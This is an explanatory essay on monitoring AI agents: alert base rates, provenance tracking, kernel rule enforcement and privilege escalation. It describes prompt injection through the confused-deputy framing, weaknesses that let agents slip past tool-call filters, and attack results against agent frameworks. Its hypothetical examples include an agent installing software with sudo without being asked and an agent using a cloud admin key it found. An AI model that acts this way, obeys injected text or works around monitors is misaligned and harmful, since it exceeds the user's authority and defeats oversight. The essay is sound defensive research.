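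CrowdStrike claims more than 99% precision for APEX, a 2025 model that analyzes command lines, process ancestry and timing together. According to a footnote, the figure comes from internal data, partly from controlled tests, and is not a guarantee. In the 10-million example, 99% precision with 9 hits a day would allow one false alert every eleven days. A product might reach that precision by alerting only on the most blatant cases. Its tests might also have included a much higher proportion of attacks than a customer would see, in which case the customer shouldn't expect the same precision.

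### Rules, classifiers and alert budgets in 2025 and 2026

Written rules still dominate in practice. Momeni and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of security operations centres used machine-learning tools for monitoring. Their own system, which Google has run on tens of thousands of machines, uses deliberately loose rules to flag anything that faintly resembles a reverse shell, and a classifier then removes most of the false alarms. The stream can reach 250 billion events a day, of which a handful become tickets for a person to investigate.

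The loose rules run before the classifier mainly because matching text against a pattern takes much less computation than running a classifier on every event. As a result, attacks that the rules miss never reach the classifier. Because real examples are scarce, one language model writes both malicious and harmless commands for training, and another checks them. Investigators' verdicts then go back into the training data, and precision has generally improved over time. However, only commands that became tickets get a verdict, so the system learns little from attacks it has missed.

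The team sets the classifier's threshold according to how many tickets it can handle in a day, so the handful of tickets shows that the system stays within that limit. That is an achievement at that volume, but the ticket count doesn't show how many attacks score below the threshold.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measures both sides of this trade-off in a simulated company. The company has 200 people, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day, which cover logins, approvals and network traffic as well as processes. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and a good deal of harmless activity that resembles them. The last column of the table gives the share of attacks each method finds if analysts start with its highest-scoring alerts and stop after ten false ones each day.

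| Method | False alerts a day | Attacks found | Found within ten false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Single-event rules | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules tuned to the company | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Rarity-weighted signals | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Rarity-weighted signals from tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |

The single-event rules find the most attacks, but they are useless in practice because their scores don't rank the attacks above thousands of false alerts.

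The sequence model raised the most false alerts of all, about one for every 30 events, because ordinary work can happen in so many different orders. The model turns each event into a short label for its source, action and outcome, plus a detail such as the program involved. For every pair of consecutive labels it has seen at least 20 times, it keeps the ten labels that most often come next, and it raises an alert when something else follows. A written sequence rule, by contrast, names the steps of a particular attack. The model ignores the time between events. It found 81% of the attacks that misused people's accounts, but they were hard to pick out among so many false alerts.

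Tuning makes the largest difference. During a 12-hour warm-up, the tuned version learns which rules fire on the harmless activity of each account or machine, then suppresses those combinations. Tuning also makes the results fragile. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules, and on those the share of attacks found fell from 85% to 22%. Results also worsened at larger scale. With ten times the people and traffic, the single-event rules produced 65,000 false alerts a day. One of the better combined methods, which had found 62% of attacks within the daily limit of ten false alerts, found 32%.

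The simulated company also faces about 35 attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 people normally would. If the company faced one a month, the best method in the table would produce roughly 330 false alerts for each attack and still miss more than a third of the attacks. The simulation also makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because it logs every system and reliably links each device to its owner.

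Results on real logs were much worse. Canale tried the methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include the work of a team hired to play the attacker. Alerts for first-time combinations of user and machine fired 32,000 times a day. When up to 100 false alerts a day were allowed, only one alert from any method pointed to the attackers. On a research dataset of process and file activity from a single computer, one method found all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false alerts a day. No method found any within the limit of ten a day. Canale didn't test detectors built for that kind of data, which might do better.

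### Adding up weak signals

A natural response to the base rate is to wait for several signals before raising an alert. Suppose that each of three signals occurs in 1% of harmless process chains. The first is a program file that is new to the machine, the second a shell started by an unusual parent, and the third a connection to an unfamiliar address. If the signals are independent, all three coincide in a harmless chain with a probability of

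0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or once in a million.

Signals on a computer are rarely independent, however. Installing new software can easily produce all three, because the installer writes new files, runs scripts and downloads components. Suppose instead that once the first signal has appeared, the second has even odds of appearing, and that once both have appeared, so does the third. The probability is then

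0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or once in 400.

Each signal still occurs in 1% of harmless chains, so checking the signals one at a time can't distinguish the two cases. But precision differs greatly between them. Suppose there are a million harmless chains and 10 hostile ones and, generously, that every hostile chain shows all three signals.

| How the signals behave in harmless chains | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
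|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Even odds after the first | 10 | 2,500 | 0.4% |
| Always together | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the second and third signals add nothing because they only repeat the first. The middle row is better than a single signal by a factor of four, but it would be better by a factor of 10,000 if the signals were independent. A rarity score can contain the same mistake if the monitor adds up the signals as though they were independent. Each signal is worth 6.6 bits on its own, so the sum is 19.9 bits, while the true rarity of the combination is 8.6 bits.

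The direct remedy is to count how often the whole combination occurs in harmless activity, but that takes a lot of data. To be reasonably confident that a combination occurs in fewer than one in a million harmless chains, a monitor would have to observe about three million such chains without seeing the combination. Another option is to compare each chain only with others from the same kind of activity. Among software installations, a new file and a script are both common, so neither should count for much. An unfamiliar address might still be informative if most installers download from a few well-known servers. This comparison only works if the monitor can recognise an installation, and an intruder may try to make an attack look like one.

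Canale compares several ways of combining the same kinds of signals, again by the share of attacks found within ten false alerts a day. Simply adding the scores finds 2%. A method called noisy-OR finds 10%. It keeps a running risk r for each person, device or service and updates it with each new signal of weight w:

```
new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)
```

The risk score is the probability that at least one of several independent warnings is right. Three warnings with a weight of 0.4 each give a risk score of 0.78, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The formula treats all warnings as independent, so three rules that react to the same installation count as three separate warnings.

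Weighting each signal by its rarity raises the share to 49%. The method divides a signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day that its rule fires. If three rules each fire 90 times a day, each signal's score drops from 0.4 to 0.04, for a combined risk of 0.12. If each fires once a day, the combined risk is 0.74, which triggers the alert.

The improvement shows how much noise comes from rules that fire constantly, but it doesn't solve the problem of dependence, because the formula weights each rule separately. Two rare rules that always fire together still count twice. The weighting can also discard useful signals. When Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day to the simulated company, the rule for programs never seen before fired so often that it lost nearly all its weight. The detection rate for attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%.

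A model trained on labelled attacks to combine the signals outperformed the fixed formula by 14 percentage points. Such a model can in principle learn that two signals usually have the same cause, though a real company would have few labelled attacks to train it on.

Combining signals from different systems also helps. Canale tested a version that passes part of the risk from one account, device or program to others that appear in the same events. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, this raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% when they left traces in several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% when they were confined to one layer. This may be because an odd login and an odd program start are less likely to share an innocent cause than two odd program starts a second apart.

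## Following influence through files and after a process ends

A process tree shows which process started a program, but not where the program's instructions came from. Those instructions can be written hours before the program runs. Suppose a developer's machine runs a clean-up script called `nightly.sh` at 02:00 every night. At 10:00 one day, the developer asks a coding agent to make the script delete old test logs too. The agent starts a shell that rewrites the file, and both exit within the hour. At 02:00 the system scheduler runs the new version, which mistakenly deletes the test data along with the logs.

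The monitor's record of the deletion would look like this:

| Role | Number | Parent | Command line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 812 | 1 | `crond` | When the machine started |
| Shell | 9040 | 812 | `/bin/sh /home/dev/nightly.sh` | 02:00:00 |
| Delete command | 9041 | 9040 | `rm -r testlogs testdata` | 02:00:01 |

The chain runs from the delete command to the shell, the scheduler and the first process on the machine, and doesn't include the agent. The record is correct, because the scheduler did start the shell, but an investigator with only the process tree would blame routine maintenance. A sequence rule wouldn't help either, because only the file links the two shells, which ran sixteen hours apart and have no useful ancestor in common.

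### Provenance graphs and four rules for spreading a mark

Provenance is the record of which processes and files may have influenced a given process or file. A monitor can store it as a provenance graph. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) describes one whose nodes are processes, files, network connections, memory areas and users, and whose edges are system calls. Each edge points in the direction of influence, so a write points from process to file and a read points from file to process. The process tree is the part of this graph that contains only process starts.

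One node may have influenced another if a path of edges in chronological order leads from the first to the second. A process that read `nightly.sh` at 09:00 can't have picked up anything that the agent's shell wrote to the file at 10:00.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its eBPF-based monitor marks the agent's process at the start, then spreads the mark according to four rules.

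| Rule | Event | What receives the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A marked process starts another | The child process |
| Write | A marked process writes to a file | The file |
| Read | A process reads a marked file | The reading process |
| Exit | A marked process ends | Its parent |

All four make the same small calculation. If u is the process or file that the influence comes from and v is the one it reaches, then:

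```
new mark(v) = mark(v) OR mark(u)
```

The calculation can add a mark but never remove one. It requires little computation because each event changes at most one process or file. Agent-Warden ignores failed operations, so a write that the kernel refuses leaves no mark.

At 10:00, the agent already has its mark. When it starts a shell, the start rule marks the shell. If the shell's process ran a different program through execve, it would keep the mark.

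The shell rewrites `nightly.sh`, and the write rule marks the file. The mark is attached to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the script wouldn't remove it. When the shell ends, the exit rule passes the shell's mark to the agent, but this changes nothing.

At 02:00 the scheduler has no mark, so shell 9040 starts without one. The shell then reads its instructions from `nightly.sh`, and the read rule marks it. When the shell starts the delete command, the start rule marks that too. An investigator can follow the edges back from the delete command to shell 9040, the script, the shell that rewrote the script, and the agent.

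When shell 9040 ends, the exit rule also marks its parent, the scheduler. Cui and colleagues want short-lived helper processes to stay connected to the work they did, and a parent often uses what its child printed. That output usually travels through a pipe, a channel between processes that Agent-Warden doesn't yet track, so the exit rule marks the parent as if it had received something. The scheduler received nothing of interest from this shell, but under the current rules, the start rule will mark every job the scheduler runs from then on. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule can link processes that passed no data to each other.

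### What the test of Agent-Warden covered

Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a prepared chain of events. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, later read the renamed file with `cat`. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain, but Langfuse, a tool that records model calls and tool calls from inside the agent's software, stopped tracking it once the file passed to the separate script.

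It did so in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks. This is good evidence that the software reliably follows its own rules. It is much weaker evidence of how useful the marks would be on a busy machine, because the test used one chain with a known answer and did not measure how many unrelated processes picked up a mark.

The delay in the test was also much shorter than sixteen hours, with the separate script reading the file tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Agent-Warden keeps file marks in memory, so they disappear if the machine restarts or if the kernel runs short of memory and discards its copy of the inode. A developer who shuts down a laptop at six and starts it again before bed would lose the link between the agent and the deletion. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks on disk, which would add work for each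 mark.

The slowdown was 0.2% to 3.5% on a workload that repeatedly created processes and read, wrote and renamed files. On the faster processor, the average slowdown was 0.2% or 1.1%, depending on how the monitor stored the marks. Both averages were smaller than the variation between rounds, so the 3.5% slowdown on the slower processor is more informative.

Agent-Warden doesn't infer an agent's intent, judge whether an action was harmful, or block anything. It also doesn't cover network connections, shared memory or files that a program maps into its memory. Omitting mapped files could matter in the scheduler example. Linux loads compiled programs by mapping them, so the read rule might not have fired if the agent had written a compiled program instead of a script.

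### When nearly everything carries the mark

Suppose the agent also adds a line to the developer's shell startup file. Every new shell reads that file, so the read rule marks every new shell. The start rule marks the programs those shells start, and the write rule marks the files those programs change. By the end of the day, nearly everything the developer has touched is marked. The exit rule speeds this up because it marks the developer's terminal shell as soon as the agent ends.

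These marks are all correct, because a mark only means that the agent may have had some influence, but they are no longer informative. If 90% of the processes on a machine carry the mark, finding it on a suspicious process provides only 0.15 bits of information, as little as learning that a coding agent has started a shell. Specialists call this over-marking dependence explosion, label creep or label explosion.

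A backtracking method from 2003 starts from something known to be bad, such as an altered system file, and reads the log backwards. It keeps only the processes and files that could have affected that file, given the order of events. On a busy machine the result could still run to thousands of items, so the method lets an administrator leave out files that connect many otherwise unrelated processes, such as the shell's command history, which many shells read when they start and write to when they end. But leaving out a file is risky, because an intruder may have used it. It is safer to trace back from several bad files and look at what the results have in common.

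Milajerdi and colleagues instead tried to separate strong links from weak ones. In their example, an intruder controls a web server, which writes to its error log as usual, and an administrator later prints the log with `cat`. The graph has a path from the intruder to `cat`, although `cat` has no part in the attack. They measure a path's strength by the smallest number of processes needed to cover it, where a process covers itself and all its descendants. The path factor is the lowest such number among all the paths between two points. It is 1 for a web server and its child, and 2 for the web server and `cat`, which somebody started separately.

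The path factor is meant to count how many programs an intruder would have to take over to control the whole path. This reasoning fits `cat`, which only prints what it reads, better than a shell, which executes what it reads. The agent's shell and the shell at 02:00 also have a path factor of 2 (setting aside the first process on the machine, from which both descend), yet whoever writes `nightly.sh` controls the second shell completely without breaking into anything. A monitor that kept only paths with a factor of 1 would drop both the link to `cat` and the link to the deletion. In their tests, Milajerdi and colleagues accepted factors up to 3, which keeps both links.

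HOLMES therefore also needed other filters. It learned from four days of harmless activity which suspicious-looking events were routine, and how many bytes normally passed between a process and a file. If a web server reads the list of user accounts once when it starts, HOLMES ignores that read but not a much larger one later. It then scored each connected group of events by the number and severity of the attack stages it contained. Across nine staged attacks, the lowest score for an attack was 608 and the highest for harmless activity was 338. The alert threshold came from the same data, so this separation is less impressive than it looks. In a two-week live trial with a threshold fixed in advance, HOLMES raised some false alarms about administrators who logged in from unfamiliar addresses, but Milajerdi and colleagues saw no missed attacks.

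Over-marking remains unsolved, and *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes it as a recurring challenge, particularly with long-running processes that build up dense histories. Agents are a difficult case of this problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model handles its input as one stream of text that may mix many sources, so it is hard to decide which parts should carry separate labels. The cautious choice is to assume that everything the model reads influences everything it does afterwards.

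*AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, treats that choice as unusable in practice because a single untrusted passage from the web would mark an agent's entire memory of a session as untrusted. AgentKernel instead labels each remembered item separately. However, an attacker may get some text through without the right label by blurring the boundaries between items.

Another option is to remove labels when they no longer serve a purpose. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents of different sizes and layouts in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Some designs slowed the spread of labels, but none fully prevented the loss of usefulness, so the researchers conclude that such systems need a controlled way to remove labels. Someone then has to decide when removal is safe, and removing a label by mistake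 loses the record of a real link.

Real logs also have gaps, which cause the opposite problem. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 serious alerts at a large internet company and found that missing log data was one of the main reasons investigations failed. Most attack chains in a sample had three to ten steps, so losing one can hide the origin. In one case, a downloaded archive contained a text file that was later renamed as a Python script. The log had no record of Python running the script, so tracing backwards ended at Explorer, the Windows file manager.

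Their system, SherAgent, has a language model read the command lines and look for the missing connection, which in this case was the renaming. It succeeded in 92% of test investigations, 31 percentage points more than the company's earlier tool. A link a model infers from a command line is weaker evidence than one the kernel recorded, but clearly better than stopping the investigation at Explorer.

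### Turning an instruction into a kernel check

A provenance graph usually helps after the damage. The same labels can also stop an action as it happens, provided that somebody has written down in advance what shouldn't happen. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe a system that does this for agents. (The first author also led the work on AgentSight.) ActPlane takes instructions of the sort that developers already write for coding agents, such as "run the tests before committing", where committing means saving a set of changes to the project's history. An agent translates each instruction into a short formal rule. In plain pseudocode, one for the developer's project would be:

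```
label every process that descends from the agent: AGENT

when a process with the label AGENT runs "git commit":
    stop it, unless the test runner has ended
    with exit code 0 since the last change to a source file
```

An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and 0 conventionally means success. The kernel has no information about which program "the tests" refers to, so the phrase has to be translated into a program name. The agent has read the project and can work out that it means `runtests`.

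ActPlane loads the rule into the kernel as an eBPF program. Each process, file and network address has a row of 64 bits, one per label, and labels spread by the same OR operation that Agent-Warden uses. For the commit rule, the kernel must also record whether the tests have passed since the last edit. The table shows how the labels and this record change over a morning's work.

| Time | Event | Successful tests since the last edit? | What ActPlane does |
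|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent edits a source file | No | Nothing |
| 10:02 | `runtests` ends with exit code 1 | No | Nothing |
| 10:03 | The agent runs `git commit` | No | Stops it and tells the agent to run the tests |
| 10:06 | The agent fixes the file | No | Nothing |
| 10:07 | `runtests` ends with exit code 0 | Yes | Nothing |
| 10:08 | The agent runs `git commit` | Yes | Allows it |
| 10:15 | The agent edits the file again | No | Nothing |
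| 10:16 | The agent runs `release.sh`, which runs `git commit` | No | Stops it and tells the agent to run the tests |

The last row shows why the check is done in the kernel. The tool call at 10:16 contains only the name of a script, so a filter that looks for `git commit` in tool calls would let it pass. The process that runs the commit still has the label AGENT, which it inherited through the script's shell.

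A rule can either block an action before it happens, end the process that attempted it, or only notify the agent. Rules can also follow data. If reading a file of passwords adds a label to the process, another rule can forbid any process with that label from contacting an outside server, except the test database.

Letting an agent write its own rules is circular in some cases. Zheng and colleagues regard the rules an agent writes during its work as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. Safety rules have to be in place before the agent starts, and the agent can add to them but can't weaken them. However, ActPlane ties its rules to the agent's process tree, so they would seem not to apply to the 02:00 clean-up job, which the scheduler starts. A label could still reach that job through the file.

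Labels in ActPlane are permanent by default, so over-marking can occur here too. Whoever writes a rule can remove its labels, and Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess that doesn't inherit them.

### How well ActPlane worked

The main test used 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced three short work sessions that broke it and two that complied, some of which came close to breaking it. A violation counted as resolved only if the tested agent learned of it and tried to comply. A language model judged the outcomes, and its verdicts agreed with the researchers' in every case they checked.

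| System | Violations resolved, out of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly disturbed, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that screens each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns that screen each tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels inside the agent's software | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three systems that work on tool calls, mostly because those systems rarely detected violations inside scripts and other files. It resolved 3.2 times as many as a version of its own engine that gave the agent only a refusal with no explanation. That version detected nearly as many violations as the full one, but the agent went on to comply in only 31% of the detected cases, compared with 98% when it received an explanation.

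ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sessions (24%), nearly always because a rule was too broad. If one session in 100 contained a violation, these rates would give about 30 false interventions for each correct one. Ordinary work is easier to judge than sessions that come close to breaking a rule, so the real ratio would probably be better, but kernel rules are as subject to the base-rate problem as any other alarm.

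A separate test used 361 workplace tasks that asked an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Before each task, another agent read the description and wrote the rules. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The danger was usually visible in the request itself, which makes it easier to write a suitable rule in advance. The rule writer would not have seen a harmful instruction that the agent first encounters on a web page halfway through its work.

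ActPlane can act only on the kernel events it monitors, so it doesn't assess the content of files or messages, can miss a different program that has the same effect as a forbidden one, and offers no protection once an intruder controls the kernel.

The slowdown ranged from 1.9%, when replaying an agent's work with 32 rules loaded, to 8.4%, when building the Linux kernel with 100 rules loaded. No rule fired during these measurements, so they leave out the time an intervention would add. With 100 rules, opening a file took about 13 microseconds instead of 0.6, a difference that adds up in a large build but is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to respond.

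## Privilege escalation and the misuse of rights already held

Every process runs under a user account, and the kernel checks that account's rights before letting the process open a file or end another process. A developer's account can usually change the developer's own files but not the operating system. Administrator rights remove most of these limits. On Linux, the root account (user ID 0) has these rights. On Windows, members of the administrators group have them, as does the SYSTEM account, which PsExec often uses.

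A child process normally inherits its parent's account, so the account rarely changes along a process chain. All five processes in the dependency update ran as the developer. A change can be a sign of privilege escalation, which means gaining rights beyond those originally granted. MITRE defines the tactic in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods, as an adversary trying to gain higher-level permissions. The examples in MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* range from root to an account with access to a specific system, so escalation doesn't have to end in full control.

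MITRE's definition also depends on who is acting and why. A process record doesn't contain that information, so an administrator's change of rights can look the same as an intruder's.

### How a monitor sees rights change

A Linux process has several user IDs. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the real user ID determines who owns the process, while the effective user ID determines what it may do (for files, Linux uses a separate ID that normally matches the effective one). The real and effective IDs differ when somebody runs a set-user-ID program, which is marked to run with the rights of its file's owner. The best-known example is sudo, which lets approved users run a command as root.

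Suppose the developer asks the agent to install a database for the whole machine, and the agent runs `sudo pkg install testdb`. The monitor would record:

| Process | Real user | Effective user | Login user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Shell | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| `sudo` | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Package manager | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| Install script | 0 | 0 | 1000 |

`sudo` changes the effective user to root and runs the package manager as root, and the install script inherits those rights. A malicious install script could therefore alter the operating system, whereas in the dependency update it could do only what the developer could do.

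The last column still identifies the developer because the login ID stays at 1000 after sudo. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) shows this with a similar example.

Elastic's *Potential Privilege Escalation via SUID/SGID* (2026), a rule for a commercial monitor, detects a process that runs as root although neither its real user nor its parent's user is root. The program must also have started without arguments, from a parent such as a Python script, a program in a temporary folder or a shell that was given a command to run. These conditions make the rule narrower than one that raised an alert whenever a root process had an ordinary parent, which would fire on every use of sudo. For example, Elastic's rule ignores `sudo pkg install testdb` because that command has arguments. An agent's shell can easily meet the condition on the parent, however, and Elastic warns of false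 alarms from automation. It advises analysts to check the parent's identity and any record of an approved change.

A sequence of events can be more informative than a single event. MITRE's *Setuid/Setgid Privilege Abuse Detection (Linux/macOS)* (2025) detects a command that adds the set-user-ID bit to a file, followed within a specified time by a process whose effective and real user IDs differ. This sequence is most suspicious in a folder that any user can write to, since administrators have little reason to keep set-user-ID programs there.

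On Windows, each process has an access token, which determines whose rights the process uses. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows may prompt the user to approve the request or enter an administrator's password. If the user is an administrator and approves the request, the new process has an elevated token but the same account name. A monitor has to record whether the token is elevated as well as the account name, or it will miss the change.

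The process tree can also mislead here. According to MITRE, SYSTEM starts the elevated process, but Windows then records the program that requested it as the parent. Attackers can use the same feature to give a process a false parent. They can also copy another user's token and apply it to a running thread (a strand of work inside a process), which changes the thread's rights without creating a new process.

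Escalation can also happen without a change in privileges between parent and child. If the scheduler ran `nightly.sh` as root, an intruder with the developer's account could add a command to the script, and the command would run as root under a parent already running as root. As with the deleted test data, only the file would connect the command to whoever wrote it.

### Stolen credentials and rights already held

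An intruder or an agent can do more damage by gaining new rights on the machine or by obtaining a credential, such as a password or key, for a different system. The simplest way is to misuse rights that the account already has.

| What happens | Example | Must rights change on this machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining new operating-system rights | An ordinary account obtains root | Yes, though the change may not be between parent and child |
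| Obtaining a credential for another system | A process reads a cloud key from a file | No |
| Misusing rights already held | An agent deletes the developer's project | No |

MITRE ATT&CK lists Credential Access, the theft of account names and passwords, as a separate tactic from Privilege Escalation. One theft can serve both purposes, since a stolen password may belong to an account with more rights.

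Research on agents often uses "privilege escalation" differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to cases where planted text leads an agent to use permissions beyond those its task requires. An agent could meet that definition by opening a file the developer's account could always open. An alert labeled "privilege escalation" might therefore mean that a process became root or only that an agent exceeded its task.

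The misuse of existing rights matters most for agents because they usually run with all of their user's rights. A developer's account can typically read login keys, change source code, publish it and delete months of work. Whoever controls the agent can do the same things without becoming root. The operating system does not block these actions because it checks whether the developer's account may read a file, not whether the developer wanted the agent to read it.

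### The confused deputy

The standard account of this problem is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The staff gave a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) permission to write to its own directory so that it could collect statistics in a file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

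Nobody broke into the system, and the compiler needed no new rights. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the user. The company's authority was meant for writing the statistics and the user's for writing the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users might have had a legitimate reason to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it.

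Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file. Since the user had none for the billing file, the compiler could not have overwritten it by mistake.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused deputy to four conditions. These conditions also fit prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as an instruction, even though the text did not come from the operator or anyone else with the authority to instruct it.

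| Condition | Hardy's compiler | An agent that reads a malicious web page |
|---|---|---|
| The requester lacks a right | The user may not write to the billing file | The page's author may not read the developer's keys |
| The deputy has the right | The compiler may write to it | The agent may read them |
| The requester makes a request | The user names the file | The page tells readers to send the keys |
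| The deputy uses the right as a result | The compiler overwrites the bills | The agent sends the keys |

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the attacker is then the effective initiator, but the authority is the user's. A process record shows whose authority was used, because it includes the user's account, but not who initiated the action.

The analogy has limits. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that in the classic case it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the user intended, because the agent can't reliably distinguish the user's request from instructions in the page it fetched. The compiler also had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so it could have declared the right authority if the system had allowed it. A language model has no such separation, so it might declare the wrong authority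 even if it had a way to declare one.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that designers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so they should limit the damage. He endorses a proposal to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to tools that the stranger shouldn't use. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers probably need several attempts to get an injection right.

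Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn much the same idea into a formal rule. Let I(a) be the set of people and agents whose information influenced an action a, and let P(u, a) mean that u has permission to perform a. The action is then privilege escalation if

∃ u ∈ I(a) such that ¬P(u, a),

or in words, if at least one of those who influenced the action could not have performed it themselves. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a report that Ben wrote. Both influenced the update, so the system allows it only if both have permission to change the record.

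They also show why a model can't enforce such a rule from the text alone. Suppose either of two people could have written a document, but only one of them has permission for the action it leads to. The text is identical in both cases, so a fixed rule based on it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. Information about who wrote the document has to come from outside the model.

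Because the rule requires a complete record of influence, it is prone to over-marking, and a single anonymous web page could block most of an agent's later work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that their system may refuse legitimate tasks. Their agent tests covered only actions that read data, so there is little evidence yet of how the system would perform in practice. Their definition of privilege escalation also excludes some harmful actions. If a colleague with permission to publish code plants an instruction that makes the agent publish a faulty version, the attack succeeds but does not count as privilege escalation.

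### Four cases on a developer's machine

The developer requested the database installation in the table of user IDs, but the record doesn't show that request. It shows that the agent's shell started `sudo`, the package manager ran as root and the login session was the developer's. A successful run of `sudo` doesn't prove approval either, because `sudo` can run without a new password prompt for a while after someone enters the password. According to MITRE's *Privileged Account Management (M1026)*, an administrator has to set this period to zero to make `sudo` require the password every time.

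Suppose the developer asked the agent only to run the tests. They fail because there is no database, so the agent installs one without asking. The record contains the same user IDs and programs as it would if the developer had requested the install. In both cases, the agent gained rights through `sudo`, which the machine's administrator had already allowed the developer's account to use. The unrequested install therefore misused an existing permission and did not defeat a control. If `sudo` asks for a password each time and only the developer knows it, a successful run is better evidence of consent, though people can approve a prompt without reading it.

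Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why the tests are slow. While searching, the agent finds an administrator's key to the company's cloud account in a file and uses the key to restart a cloud database server. A monitor that records file reads would show the agent's process opening the file and later connecting to the cloud provider. The process's user ID would remain 1000 throughout, even though the agent can now shut down systems unrelated to the developer's laptop.

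The connection is normally encrypted, so the local record doesn't show whether the agent used the key or what it did with the key. The provider's log may show both, but it is likely to identify the key's owner, not the process that used the key. If the agent had sent the key to someone else, who then used it from another machine, the local record would contain only the read and an outgoing connection. An alert on every read of such a file wouldn't reliably indicate misuse, because coding agents can trigger it during permitted work.

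Some services perform privileged work on request. Docker, for example, runs other programs in isolated containers. An agent that needs a container runs a small client under the developer's account. The client passes the request to a service, which in a standard installation has been running as root since the machine started, and the service arranges for the container to start. In the process tree, the client therefore descends from the agent, while the container's processes descend from the service, and there is no change from an ordinary account to root along either branch.

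Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they monitored agents with eBPF in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They had to follow every Docker-related command on the machine as well as the agent's own descendant processes. That worked in virtual machines set up for one agent, but on a shared machine it would also pick up other people's containers.

The login ID does not help here. According to a 2017 message on the Linux-audit mailing list, a service started by systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, belongs to no user's session, so its login ID is always −1. The login ID can be more misleading when somebody starts the service by hand. In a case from the archive of Red Hat's mailing lists, one user started an application from their own session and a second user then opened files through it. The audit log attributed every access to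 the first user.

To find out who asked for the container, an investigator would need the service's log or have to match the client and the container by time. The process record also doesn't show whether the service checked that the developer's account was entitled to the result. If the service does privileged work for anyone who can contact it, it can be misused as Hardy's compiler was.

### What tests of four agent frameworks found

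Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the language model as an untrusted user, the software around it as the kernel, and tools as system calls. An operating system has to protect itself whatever its users type, so they argue that an agent's software should remain secure even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

They examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's machine, and three similar frameworks. IronClaw is a security-focused version, Nanobot is a deliberately small one, and NemoClaw is a wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. They left out coding agents, whose tools and environments are usually more tightly controlled, so the results apply only partly to the developer's agent.

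The four frameworks had limited privilege controls. IronClaw had four broad tool permissions, such as reading files in the workspace, but finer controls were uncommon. Ideally, a tool that fetches the weather would have no access to private emails, but none of the frameworks deliberately isolated one tool's data from another's. In all four, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could also reach the check.

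The researchers then tried 16 attacks, some through messages to the agent and others through add-ons it installed. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each framework.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and programs run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, tools and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
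| Protection of the machine and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
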